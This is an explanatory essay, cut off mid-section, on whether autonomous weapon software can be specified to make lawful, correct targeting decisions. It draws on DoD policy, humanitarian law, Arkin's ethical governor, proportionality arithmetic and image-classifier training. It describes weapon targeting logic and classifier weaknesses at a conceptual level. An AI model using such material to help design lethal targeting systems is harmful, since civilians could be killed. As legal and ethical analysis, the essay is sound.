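# Can software engineers specify an autonomous weapon's correct decision in every engagement?

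## What the software decides, and what a correct decision would be

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself after a person has switched it on. Navies have used such weapons for decades against missiles that arrive too fast for a crew to respond, and arms makers now test small drones that search the ground for vehicles and strike them. The software, not the person who starts the weapon, determines which object it hits. Engineers wrote that software months or years earlier, without seeing the place where the weapon would be used. Engineers, lawyers and diplomats disagree about whether anyone can settle in advance what the software should do in every encounter, and about how much it matters if nobody can.

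The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to use force against it. The definition includes weapons that an operator can watch and stop, as long as they need no further input to attack. The wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed an update. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a hasty one.

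A loitering munition is an armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then flies into it. An operator might send one to attack armoured vehicles inside a set area for one hour. The operator chooses the kind of target, the place and the time, and the software chooses which vehicle to attack.

Those choices do not take the munition outside the definition. The department classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Such a group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a particular model of tank. An operator who sees four tanks on a road and sends a homing munition after those four is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon, but the munition would be an autonomous weapon if the operator sent it after any tank in the valley. The homing software could be identical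 in both cases, because the classification depends on how much the operator has already decided.

Diplomats have worked on their own definition in a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (the CCW GGE on LAWS), which meets under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group's working draft, the *Rolling Text* (2025), defines such a system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks, even if an operator has set the parameters of the target. In a United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained that a weapon still counts if it determines for itself which objects within a class to attack. The loitering munition is therefore autonomous under the UN wording too. The verb "identify" was contentious. An earlier draft had only "select and engage", and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report,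 Vol. 13, No. 4*, a bulletin from disarmament campaigners, ranks the choice of verbs among the most debated issues of that week's talks. Each added verb can narrow the category, because a weapon must then perform that step as well.

### The steps of an engagement

Here, an engagement is one occasion on which the weapon must decide whether to attack something it has detected. Each engagement has six steps, which for the loitering munition are as follows.

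- Detect: the software marks a patch of the camera image as an object and not as background.
- Classify: it assigns the object to a kind, such as tank, lorry or tractor.
- Identify: it settles whose tank this is and whether it is one of the vehicles the operator wants attacked.
- Decide: it attacks, holds fire or refers the case to a person.
- Attack: it steers the munition into the vehicle.
- Assess: something checks whether the attack worked. A munition that destroys itself cannot do this, so another sensor or a person must.

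Software already performs most of these steps in weapons now in service. Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that defends ships against missiles and aircraft. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, quotes the US Navy's description of it as carrying out its own search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment. Those functions cover the whole sequence, but the middle steps are comparatively easy for Phalanx because an object closing on a warship at missile speed needs little identification. According to a count that Saxon cites, at least thirty countries have defensive systems of this general type, under human supervision, for attacks that leave people too little time to react.

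Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition in service since the 1990s, searches a wide area for signals from enemy air-defence radars and attacks the source. Nobody needs to know the radar's location at launch. Saxon concludes that the last decision a human makes is to launch the weapon. The manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, has given conflicting accounts. Its publicity described a weapon that operates autonomously and loiters for many hours, but in 2015 its press office told Saxon that a person always takes part in acquiring the target and that no current system has the loitering mode. If the publicity is right, Harpy detects, classifies and attacks targets itself, but it does so on very little information. A radar signal is good evidence that a radar is present but doesn't show who is standing next to it.

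The Swedish demonstration of January 2026 came closer to the munition in the example. According to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, a small drone from BAE Systems Bofors, running software by the Swedish company Scaleout Systems, flew over a snow-covered test range and found several objects. It ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People had set the parameters and pressed the start button, and a pilot with a continuous connection stood by but did not step in. The account shows detection, ranking and attack running on a small airframe, but it is thin evidence of reliability because it describes a single strike, which BAE's own release on the event leaves out. Ranking also only determines which object to attack first, not whether to attack at all, which is a question a test range hardly raises.

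Software that only recommends targets to people falls outside the definition. Such a decision-support system may detect, classify and rank targets, but a person decides whether to attack and gives the order. A Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The same report describes a revised US targeting doctrine, which the military has not released publicly, that foresees a move to systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. Whether a system meets the definition therefore depends on what the person actually does, and the same recognition software could be used in either kind of system.

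### What makes a decision correct

International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, sets three rules that any attack must satisfy.

- Distinction: an attacker may aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians who take no part in the fighting or at civilian objects.
- Proportionality: an attacker must not strike if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage that the strike should bring.
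- Precautions in attack: those who plan and carry out an attack must do what is feasible to check the target and spare civilians, and must call the attack off if it proves unlawful.

The rules bind states and people, not machines, so a "lawful decision" by the munition is shorthand for an attack that the people who sent it could lawfully make.

A correct decision must be lawful and must also match what the operator wanted. If the munition struck an enemy supply lorry, the attack might be lawful and still be an error, because the order was for armoured vehicles. The Department of Defense calls such a case an "unintended engagement", which it defines as force against persons or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, including civilian harm beyond what the law and the commander's intent allow.

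A specification is a statement of what software must do. For a weapon, it is a function, a rule that assigns to every situation exactly one of three actions: attack, hold fire, or ask a human. A few rows for the munition might look like this.

| Situation | Correct action |
|---|---|
| An enemy tank crosses an empty field in the set area, 20 minutes after launch | Attack |
| The same tank, 61 minutes after launch | Hold fire |
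| The same tank within the hour, halted, its crew beside it with raised hands | Hold fire |
| A tank of a model that both armies use, its markings under mud | Ask a human |
| An enemy tank passes a bus full of civilians | Open to dispute |

The full table would need a row for every situation the munition could meet. If the engineers leave a row out, the program still produces some action from whatever data arrive, but it is an action nobody chose.

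A default rule to hold fire in any situation not on the list would complete the table, but it would not make every decision correct, because the software receives only sensor data about the situation. Let *S* be the set of situations and *c*(*s*) the correct action in situation *s*. The sensors turn *s* into data *h*(*s*), and the program *p* assigns an action to the data. The program is correct in *s* when *p*(*h*(*s*)) = *c*(*s*). Let *s*₁ be a tank whose crew is fighting and *s*₂ the same tank with its crew surrendering on the far side, out of the camera's view. The data are the same, *h*(*s*₁) = *h*(*s*₂), so the program must act the same way in both. The correct actions differ, so the program is wrong in at least one of them, however carefully the engineers wrote it. The default is not triggered because nothing in the data marks *s*₂ as unusual.

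Asking a human operator helps only if the operator has another source of information, since the munition's camera feed would show them the same tank. It also requires a working radio link, so under jamming the software can only attack or hold fire. The Department of Defense requires something close to the table's cautious entries. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its commander's intended limits must break off or get further input from the operator.

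### Three separate questions

Arguments about whether engineers can "specify" a weapon's decisions often run together three questions that can have different answers.

Some situations may have no single correct decision. In the case of the tank beside the bus, two conscientious commanders with the same facts may disagree about whether the expected deaths would be excessive. If neither is mistaken, the table has no single right entry for that row. A specification could still list the actions that a reasonable commander might take and accept any of them. That requirement is coherent, though weaker than requiring one correct decision.

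One rule written beforehand, "Attack only what the law and the operator's orders permit", covers every row, but a computer cannot apply it until someone defines its terms using things that sensors can measure. The rule then covers only what they thought to define, and this problem is especially serious for the legal rules.

Software that learned to recognise tanks from thousands of labelled images contains no line of code that defines a tank, so the engineers cannot check it against their table by reading the code. They have to run it on examples and infer how it will behave in other cases.

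A program that sorts a list of names has a correct output for every list, one sentence can define that output, and a short proof can establish that the program produces it. Ordinary programming often meets these three conditions easily. Chess meets only the first two. Every position has at least one move that preserves the best result perfect play could secure, and that description defines a correct move, but no program can be relied on to find one in every position. A targeting decision could fail to meet any of the three conditions.

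### Verification and validation

Engineers verify software by checking that it meets its specification. They validate it by checking that the specification matches what the real task needs.

Suppose the specification requires the munition to stop attacking after one hour. A programmer writes the timer so that it restarts whenever the power supply flickers, and after a brief fault the munition keeps searching for targets for forty minutes past the limit. The specification was correct, but the code did not follow it. Verification is meant to catch this kind of error, and a test that interrupts the power would expose it.

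Suppose the specification requires a munition to attack any tracked vehicle with an armoured hull, and the code implements this correctly. Armies also build ambulances on such hulls. If the munition destroys one, it has done what was specified. Comparing the code with the specification would not reveal the mistake, because the mistake is in the specification. Validation has to catch it, so someone must think of armoured ambulances, or encounter one in a realistic trial, before the weapon is used in war.

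Both kinds of error fall within the Department of Defense's definition of failure, which covers software coding errors as well as unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Saxon explains that software fails "in a conceptual sense", through mistakes in the code or design errors that make separate systems interact badly, rather than breaking as a mechanical part does. He advises designers to assume that the software is faulty until the most rigorous tests show otherwise. That advice is demanding but familiar for coding errors, and it is harder to follow when the failure comes from a situation that neither the designers nor the testers had in mind.

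### Two positions on unforeseen situations

States disagreed over autonomous weapons at a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The conference agreed to work for two years towards an instrument that may or may not be legally binding.

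Critics hold that unforeseeable situations make such weapons, or at least the less predictable ones, unacceptable. They argue that a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will attack cannot ensure that the attack will be lawful. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target humans directly, and to restrict the others. The ICRC's working paper (2026) would limit their use to military objectives by nature, meaning objects such as tanks that are military in themselves rather than because of how someone is using them. The loitering munition targets such objects, so it is an easier case than a weapon that targets lorries or people. Saxon objects more broadly that as weapons get faster, people will at best be "programmers of the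 law", which he considers a poor substitute for reasoning about the case at hand.

Defenders answer that no weapon or soldier has ever met a standard of complete foresight. An artillery crew cannot call back a shell when a bus turns into the road, and tired soldiers misread what they see. Defenders say autonomous weapons should be compared with these alternatives. A table with "hold fire" in every row would be perfectly safe but would make the weapon useless. Department of Defense policy also tolerates some failure. Under that policy, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, not never engaging targets.

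The comparison with soldiers is fair only if the software makes similar errors, and it may not. A soldier can notice that something is strange and hesitate, but a program that cannot detect the strangeness carries on, and every munition with the same software will make the same mistake in the same conditions. Engineers who find such an error can correct it in every copy, which nobody can do with soldiers. But in war, they may discover the error only through an unintended engagement.

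## Writing the law of targeting as rules a computer can apply

The shortest rule for the loitering munition has two conditions:

> Attack if the object is an armoured vehicle and is inside the set area.

A program can check the area by comparing coordinates, and image-recognition software can attempt the rest. But a munition that followed this rule would destroy ambulances and kill soldiers who had surrendered. Most of the law against doing so is in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its targeting rules as customary law. Engineers can add exceptions to bring the rule into line with the treaty, but those exceptions have exceptions too.

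### Revising the rule case by case

Armies capture and reuse each other's tanks. The munition should spare an enemy model with a friendly crew and attack a friendly model with an enemy crew, so the rule has to depend on who is using the vehicle. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A working enemy tank easily meets both conditions, a burnt-out one does not, and an abandoned one that a farmer is towing away is debatable. Markings are an unreliable guide because the treaty forbids attacking under the enemy's insignia but allows camouflage and decoys. A crew may lawfully cover its own markings, and an army may put out inflatable tanks.

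Suppose the tank's crew climbs out with raised hands. Article 41 forbids attacks on a person who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight), including anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender. The protection lasts only while that person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. It applies to each person separately, so if the driver surrenders while the gunner keeps firing, only the driver is protected. The tank itself remains a military objective, and the attacker may want to destroy it once the crew has walked clear, but the treaty does not specify a safe distance. Its proportionality formula is little help because it counts harm to civilians, and a surrendering soldier is not a civilian.

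Article 37 prohibits pretending to surrender in order to kill, which is a form of perfidy, but an attacker may not shoot on suspicion of it. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that the attacker must hold fire until the enemy's actions expose the trick. He thinks this makes the programmer's job easier, because the rule depends on what people do and not on what they think. The official commentary he quotes lists standard signs of surrender, such as soldiers raising their hands or waving a white flag, aircraft waggling their wings, and ships lowering their flags. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom Heller is answering, holds that the signs vary between countries and kinds of unit, so recognising a surrender means recognising an intention. A tank crew afraid to climb out might signal surrender by turning its gun to the rear, which the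 commentary Heller quotes does not list.

A crew may also be too badly hurt to fight. Article 41 protects people too wounded to defend themselves, but a gunner with a broken leg who keeps firing remains a target. The ICRC defines the wounded by their need for medical assistance, which often isn't visible. The article covers anyone whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as out of the fight. That wording doesn't settle whether the standard is what a soldier with binoculars would have noticed, such as blood on the hatch, or only what the munition's camera could detect.

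An armoured ambulance meets every condition so far, because it is a working armoured vehicle in enemy use. Articles 12 and 21 protect medical vehicles, so the engineers add an exception for them. But an ambulance that carries ammunition forward can lose its protection. For civilian medical units, Article 13 requires a warning before protection ends, with time to comply where appropriate, and the First Geneva Convention sets similar terms for military ones. A munition that has no means of contacting the enemy cannot give that warning. Under Article 13, light weapons that staff carry to defend themselves and their patients, an armed escort, and soldiers on board for medical reasons do not remove a unit's protection.

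If people are sheltering from shellfire behind the tank, Article 50 requires an attacker who doubts whether one of them is a civilian to treat that person as one. Article 51 protects civilians except while they take a direct part in hostilities. A civilian passing shells up to the turret is probably a lawful target while doing so, but one handing up bread is not. Article 52 has a similar presumption for houses, schools and similar objects, but it deals with doubt about how someone is using a civilian object. It does not set how certain software must be that a shape is a tank and not a tractor before treating it as a tank.

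Civilians near a tank do not make it immune from attack. Article 51 forbids the crew from using them as shields, but if the crew does so anyway, the attacker still has its duties towards them. A rule to hold fire if civilians are near would therefore be stricter than the law, and a rule to ignore civilians near tanks would break it.

Under Article 57, on precautions, an attacker choosing between military objectives that offer a similar advantage must also pick the one likely to endanger civilians least. The correct decision about a tank beside a bus may thus depend on a second tank in an empty field two kilometres away, which the munition has not found yet. A talk published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021) describes the duty of precaution as continuous, usually lasting up to the attack and sometimes into it. According to *Principle of precautions*, from CCDCOE, a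 NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, a higher risk to civilians requires more care. Queguiner, writing in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, calls the precaution rules clear standards of conduct despite their flexible wording. They may well be clear to an experienced commander, but a programmer would have to turn "more care" into a number of extra seconds of observation or extra passes over the target.

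After these revisions, the munition may attack if:

- the object is a working armoured vehicle in enemy use, inside the set area;
- it is not a medical vehicle, or it has lost its protection and ignored any warning that the law requires;
- the attack is not aimed at anyone who is surrendering or disabled by wounds, unless that person has resumed fighting or is trying to escape;
- the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the military advantage;
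- no other target offers a similar advantage with less danger to civilians;
- all of this stays true until impact.

Only the area is ready for a computer to check. Whether software can recognise a surrender or an ambulance from sensor data is a separate problem. The condition about excessive harm would be hard to program even with perfect sensor data.

### Proportionality as a calculation

Article 51 prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". To turn this into arithmetic, let *H* be the expected harm, *A* the anticipated advantage, and *k* the amount of harm that one unit of advantage can justify. The attack is unlawful if *H* > *kA*. A program could check this inequality in microseconds if someone supplied the three numbers.

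*H* is the easiest to estimate. Militaries already have methods for estimating collateral damage, and Heller notes that engineers could program them into a weapon. But suppose twenty passengers are on the bus and each has a 5% chance of dying, independently of the others. The expected number of deaths is 20 × 0.05 = 1. A 5% chance that all twenty die together gives the same figure, and the treaty does not specify whether an attacker should treat those two risks alike. The formula also covers injuries and damage to property, so estimating *H* also requires deciding how to weigh deaths, injuries and ruined houses against each other.

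The inputs can also be poor. A Just Security article on Israeli strikes in Gaza criticises a statistical method that used mobile phone data to estimate how many civilians were present. The network often failed, people in wartime crowd together instead of spreading out evenly, and small children and the elderly may not carry phones.

*A* depends on plans that the munition may not know. The tank in its camera view might be guarding the only bridge that a friendly brigade plans to cross at dawn, or it might have broken down on a road that neither army wants any more. The commander might also want it left alone because it is leading a reconnaissance drone to the enemy's headquarters. The image would be the same in all three cases. In another Just Security article, the writer objects to judging commanders by the results of their attacks, partly because outside observers often can't see the military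 advantage. The objection is aimed at civilian critics, but a munition without access to the campaign plan is in the same position.

Lawyers also dispute what may go into *A*. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL's Proportionality Rule* (2025) criticises Israeli experts for weighing civilian deaths against the survival of the state, when the rule allows only the advantage from a specific attack. EJIL: Talk!'s *Joint Symposium* points out that there is no common understanding of what constitutes an "attack". If a commander launches thirty munitions, the attack could be the whole launch or each munition's dive. Counting the launch as one attack would let a large advantage in one place offset civilian deaths in another.

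The hardest number to supply is *k*, since harm and advantage have no common unit. Jeroen van den Boogaard, whom Heller quotes, gives the example of weighing vital civilian infrastructure against a tank with four soldiers. Elliot Winter has proposed comparing the number of civilians the attack would kill with the number of people the military gain would save. This provides a common unit, but somebody must still forecast what the tank would have done if it had survived, and decide how many soldiers saved can justify one dead civilian, since "excessive" does not simply mean "greater". Heller doubts this approach because he thinks the two sides cannot always be quantified and any attempt to quantify them involves value judgements.

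### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried to build such a program. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), working with US Army funding, described a prototype "ethical governor", which they named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. It works in this order:

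1. Recognition software labels the target and gives a certainty *λ*. The governor goes on only if *λ* reaches a threshold *τ* that people set before the mission.
2. The program turns what it knows into statements that are true or false, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
3. It checks the prohibitions, *F*₁ to *F*ₙ, most of which come from the law of war. If any of them applies, it blocks the attack and reports the reason.
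4. It checks the obligations, *O*₁ to *O*ₘ, which come from the orders for the mission. If none requires an attack, it blocks the attack.
5. It searches for a weapon and a release point that keep the damage acceptable, a condition *P*. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

The attack goes ahead only if

(*λ* ≥ *τ*) and not (*F*₁ or … or *F*ₙ) and (*O*₁ or … or *O*ₘ) and *P*.

The design makes doing nothing the default. It also requires two-key permission to change the legal prohibitions, which makes them harder to alter than the orders for one mission.

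For *P*, the prototype used a table with military necessity rated from 1 to 5. The governor allowed no collateral damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5. The table supplies the missing rule for weighing military necessity against collateral damage, but Arkin and colleagues described its values as purely hypothetical.

They demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone armed with missiles and 500-pound bombs. In one scenario, enemy soldiers gathered for a funeral in a cemetery inside the kill zone. The governor blocked the attack because the programmers had classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark and prohibited attacks on any target near one. The presence of mourners played no part. The prohibition is stricter than Article 53 of the treaty, which forbids hostile acts against monuments and places of worship that form part of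 a people's heritage but does not forbid attacking soldiers who stand near one. An ordinary cemetery may not even qualify for that protection. The programmers had used distance from a mapped site in place of a legal judgement.

In the other scenario, the drone found an enemy convoy between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected release points where the bomb would damage either building and chose one where it might kill the people in the taxi. The governor starts with the most effective weapon and searches all the release points for the one that does the least damage. It tries a less effective weapon only if no release point is acceptable. The bomb had a 90% chance of destroying the convoy and could harm civilians within 2,000 feet, while the missile had a 20% chance and could harm civilians within 20 feet. Because the governor found an acceptable release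 point for the bomb, it never compared the bomb with the missile. A lawyer might ask whether the duty to spare civilians allows the program to skip that comparison.

The demonstration doesn't explain why a taxi's occupants count as "low" damage. It is also inconsistent about the necessity of the attack, which it calls relatively low in the set-up and moderate later.

These tests showed that a program can apply prohibitions consistently once it has the right true-or-false statements, and can explain why it blocked an attack. The tests did not cover how to establish whether those statements were true. Arkin and colleagues called accurate target discrimination a major assumption of the research, and they had not yet chosen a method for combining evidence about a target. Arkin later told Hyman, a technology journalist, that he did not know whether the Defense Department intended to use the design.

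In the case of the tank beside the bus, the governor would allow an attack at necessity 3 with medium damage. It would forbid the same attack if someone had entered the necessity as 2, or if the damage estimator had returned "high". The two commanders who disagree about the bus would enter different values, and the program would return the decision that each already favored.

### Why legal terms leave cases unsettled

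Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist and prominent opponent of autonomous weapons, argues that no sensor could help a robot determine whether an attack is proportionate, and that the decision requires human judgement. He adds that in wars where fighters wear no uniforms, knowing whom to attack depends on understanding other people's intentions. The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that the values of lives and military objectives are not fixed, and that people partly set them as they make the judgement. Heller quotes both to dispute them.

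Sharkey's objection is largely about what machines can sense and understand, so better machines could weaken it. Better machines would not help if Asaro is right, because there is no value for a program to look up before the judgement is made.

Akkus (2020) goes further in *Autonomous Weapon Systems Under International Law* and concludes that the law's vague terms and the limits of current technology make it impossible to turn those terms into code. That is too sweeping, because some of the law's terms are less vague than others. For example, the governor could represent a ban on damaging a particular hospital as a shape on a map.

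In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car or a bus, but the word "vehicle" does not settle whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty in general rules their "open texture". The term "armoured vehicle" has it too. A tank is a clear case, but an armoured bulldozer clearing rubble from a street is not. Heller quotes a passage in which Daniele Amoroso and colleagues apply Hart's term to the "reasonable military commander", the legal standard on which judgements of proportionality rely.

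Hart argued that lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. If they ban vehicles from a park, for example, nobody has to choose between peace in the park and the pleasure of children until someone arrives with an electric toy car. For weapon software, this means that some entries in the table of correct decisions do not exist yet, and engineers cannot find them by studying the treaty. In Hart's account, a court or an official makes the missing choice when the case comes up. An engineer writing the software has to make it months earlier, before the facts are known, and may not notice doing so.

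Hart thought that rules settle most cases. A tank firing from an empty field is one of these. He also accepted that people could write rules for every possibility in advance if the world had only a finite number of features and they knew every way these could combine.

### Settling the hard questions before launch

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that the software need not make a legal judgement that a person has already made. In a United Nations paper, Arkin compared the robot with a soldier who acts only in support of an assigned mission. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) built a prototype adviser that addresses the operator's responsibility before the mission, and they examined the consequences of letting operators override the constraints. A commander who knows about the dawn crossing can give the tank at the bridge a high value,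 which resolves much of the difficulty about *A*.

The value can go out of date. If the enemy blows up the bridge twenty minutes after launch, the tank guarding it may hardly matter, but the munition still has the old number. The commander can correct it over a radio link unless the enemy is jamming it. A one-hour limit reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

A commander can also avoid the comparison by ordering the munition to hold fire if it detects anyone other than the crew within, say, 200 metres. The engineers need every attack the rule permits to be lawful, and they accept that the munition will pass up some lawful attacks. The prohibition on firing near the cemetery worked the same way.

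Writing a rule that stays well clear of doubtful cases is the most promising way to program a vague law, because engineers don't have to define where those cases begin. It does not help with facts that the sensors miss, such as a crew surrendering on the far side of a tank. An enemy who learns that the munition holds fire near buses can also avoid attack by parking beside them, even though the treaty forbids this.

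Many targets raise few hard questions. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, whom Heller cites, point to missile defence and attacks on submarines, where few or no civilians are present. Heller adds that uniforms make many combatants recognisable as lawful targets by sight alone. He also thinks that a target of exceptional value would be easy for a machine, because only massive civilian harm would be excessive. That last case is less reassuring than he suggests, because a setting that permits heavy civilian losses makes a mistake about the target's identity far more harmful. The other examples are sound, but they support using the weapon in particular places and don't cover a munition that searches for tanks near a town.

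Soldiers also work from incomplete rules. Heller sees no reason to believe that they judge proportionality any better than machines would, and Anderson, Daniel Reisner and Waxman report that many military lawyers doubt whether soldiers can apply the test. Arkin likewise argues that people struggle to identify legitimate targets in the confusion of battle. In a passage reproduced in Tufts University course slides, he says he does not expect an unmanned system to be perfectly ethical. These points are a good answer to anyone who demands a complete rulebook only from machines. We need evidence to determine how often people err and whether that is the right standard for software.

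Heller discusses a Human Rights Watch example in which a frightened mother runs towards two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. He concedes that if the guns look real and the mother shouts nothing that explains the scene, a human would understand it better than a machine, although he doubts that an exhausted and terrified soldier would. No written rule covers that scene for the soldier either, but the soldier can respond to details that nobody listed, whereas a program built like the governor can use only the statements its designers gave it.

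### When lawyers disagree about the answer

*Unreliable protection* (2020), by Daniel Statman, Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, tested whether experts agree on how much harm to civilians a given military advantage justifies. It surveyed 289 academics in law and the ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the participants judged how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in two wartime scenarios. Neither the academics nor the officers came reasonably close to agreement. Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian casualties than American officers did. Sulitzeanu-Kenan said that the researchers had hoped the experts would supply the coefficient that converts military value into permitted casualties (*k*), "but they couldn't".

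*Unreliable Protection* also reports that the academics and officers, unlike the laypeople, did well on a test of whether their answers responded to the relevant factors. They had a sense of what should count, but no common number. Most experts would probably accept the general shape of the governor's table, which permits more damage as necessity rises, but argue about the particular entries. Two scenarios are also a small sample, and experts who disagree about an exact limit can still agree that killing a hundred people to destroy one lorry would be excessive.

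The experts' disagreement is at least good evidence that some engagements have no single answer that an engineer could look up. It is not proof, because doctors also disagree about diagnoses that an autopsy later settles. But no later discovery could settle how many bus passengers a tank is worth, and the treaty contains no further text to consult. *In Bello Proportionality*, a later paper by the same researchers, argues that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on the experts' ability to give practical guidance.

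Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute concludes that, since experts cannot agree on the number, the law should look at the steps an army took before the attack and how it investigated afterwards. Reviewers can ask a commander what he knew and why he went ahead. For the munition, much of the process they would have to examine took place when engineers chose the thresholds.

The weaker kind of specification accepts any action a reasonable commander might take, so each situation *s* has a set of correct actions, *C*(*s*). For the surrendering crew, the set contains only "hold fire". For the tank beside the bus, it might also contain "attack" and "ask a human". But the engineers still have to decide how many passengers would make "attack" incorrect, and the experiment suggests that experts would choose different numbers.

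Engineers could require the munition to hold fire wherever a substantial number of competent lawyers would object. Holding fire cannot violate the proportionality rule, which forbids some attacks but never requires one. People can still die as a result, because a tank left intact may go on to shell a village or a friendly position. Commanders and governments have to decide how much of that risk to accept, and a programmer cannot derive the answer from the treaty.

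## Recognising a lawful target from sensor data

Few lawyers would dispute that the munition may attack an enemy tank firing from an empty field and must spare a working ambulance built on the same hull. The software has to tell the two apart using sensor data that is not labelled "military objective" or "combatant". A camera supplies a grid of brightness values, a thermal camera supplies temperatures, a radio receiver supplies the frequency and timing of pulses, and successive images show how an object moves. Engineers look for measurements that usually accompany the legally relevant facts, and the software acts on those measurements.

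### Measurements that stand in for legal facts

For the loitering munition, the substitutions might look like this.

| Fact that matters | Measurement that stands in for it | A case where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| The object is an armoured vehicle | Outline of a hull, tracks and turret | An inflatable copy |
| It is in working order | Heat from the engine | A wreck that is still burning |
| The enemy is using it | Markings, position, direction of travel | A captured tank on its way back to friendly lines |
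| A person is fighting | A long, thin object in the person's hands | A farmer with a spade |
| A person is surrendering | Raised arms | A wounded gunner who cannot lift his |

Harpy, the Israeli munition that homes in on radars, relies on an unusually good stand-in, because little else transmits like an air-defence radar. Using several measurements also helps, since few other objects combine a tank's outline, engine heat and way of moving. The stand-ins in the last two rows are much weaker because they concern what people are doing, and quite different activities can look alike from the air.

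Distance makes this worse. Suppose the munition's camera produces an image 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view. From one kilometre away, the image covers a strip of ground about 1,150 metres across, so a seven-metre tank is about 12 pixels long and a person standing next to it is less than one pixel wide. From 100 metres, the tank is about 116 pixels long and the person about 8 pixels wide, which may be enough to make out raised arms. But a munition diving at 50 metres per second reaches the tank two seconds later. A zoom lens would show the crew sooner, but its narrower view might leave out the bus.

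### Learning from labelled examples

Nobody has found a way to write down, in brightness values, what a tank looks like from every angle, in every light and half behind a hedge. Engineers therefore train a classifier, a program that assigns objects to classes, by giving it examples. The usual kind is a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training goes like this:

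1. People collect images, draw a box around each object and attach a label such as "tank", "lorry" or "tractor".
2. The network turns the pixels in a box into a score for each class. The scores add up to 1.
3. The training program calculates an error, commonly −ln *q*, where *q* is the score for the class on the label. If *q* is 0.9 the error is 0.11, and if *q* is 0.1 the error is 2.3.
4. The program changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats the process with other images, often millions of times.

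Images captured in flight have no labels. Software marks an object in the image, and the network returns scores, for example 0.91 for tank, 0.06 for lorry and 0.03 for tractor. The program treats the object as a tank if the tank score reaches a threshold that people have set.

Armies already use this sequence in systems that advise people. Machine-learning models in the Maven Smart System, a US targeting platform, classify objects in radar, video and satellite data and give each possible detection a confidence score, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. Russia's Svod system finds targets in drone and satellite images with YOLO, an object detector commonly used by civilians, Asia Times reports.

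With this method, most of the specification lies in the choice of images and labels. Someone has to decide whether to label a burnt-out tank "tank", and whether an armoured ambulance belongs with the tanks, in its own class or in none. If the engineers collected no images of ambulances, the network has no ambulance class. Because the scores must add up to 1, an ambulance's score is then divided among tank, lorry and tractor, and its tracked hull makes "tank" likely to score highest. The labeller usually sees a single picture and cannot know whether the crew had just surrendered. The labels therefore describe kinds of vehicle, and much of the information needed to judge whether a target is lawful never enters the training.

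A label also doesn't show which part of the picture led to it. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to separate wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to label a picture "wolf" if it contained snow. A tank classifier could likewise rely on the background if most of the tanks in its training pictures came from one army's training ground and most of the tractors from farms.

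Engineers test a classifier on images that they held back from training. The test is informative when those images differ from the training images in the ways that battlefield images will. If both sets come from the same military training ground on the same afternoons, a classifier that has learned to recognise the site rather than the targets will pass. The engineers have then verified the program against the labels without validating the labels and images against the real task.

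### Rare targets and the threshold

*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argues that models of this kind produce statistical inferences and so always have some margin of error. That is right, but human observers make errors too. For a weapon, the size of the error and where it occurs are what matter. A classifier that sounds very accurate can still be wrong most of the times it reports a target.

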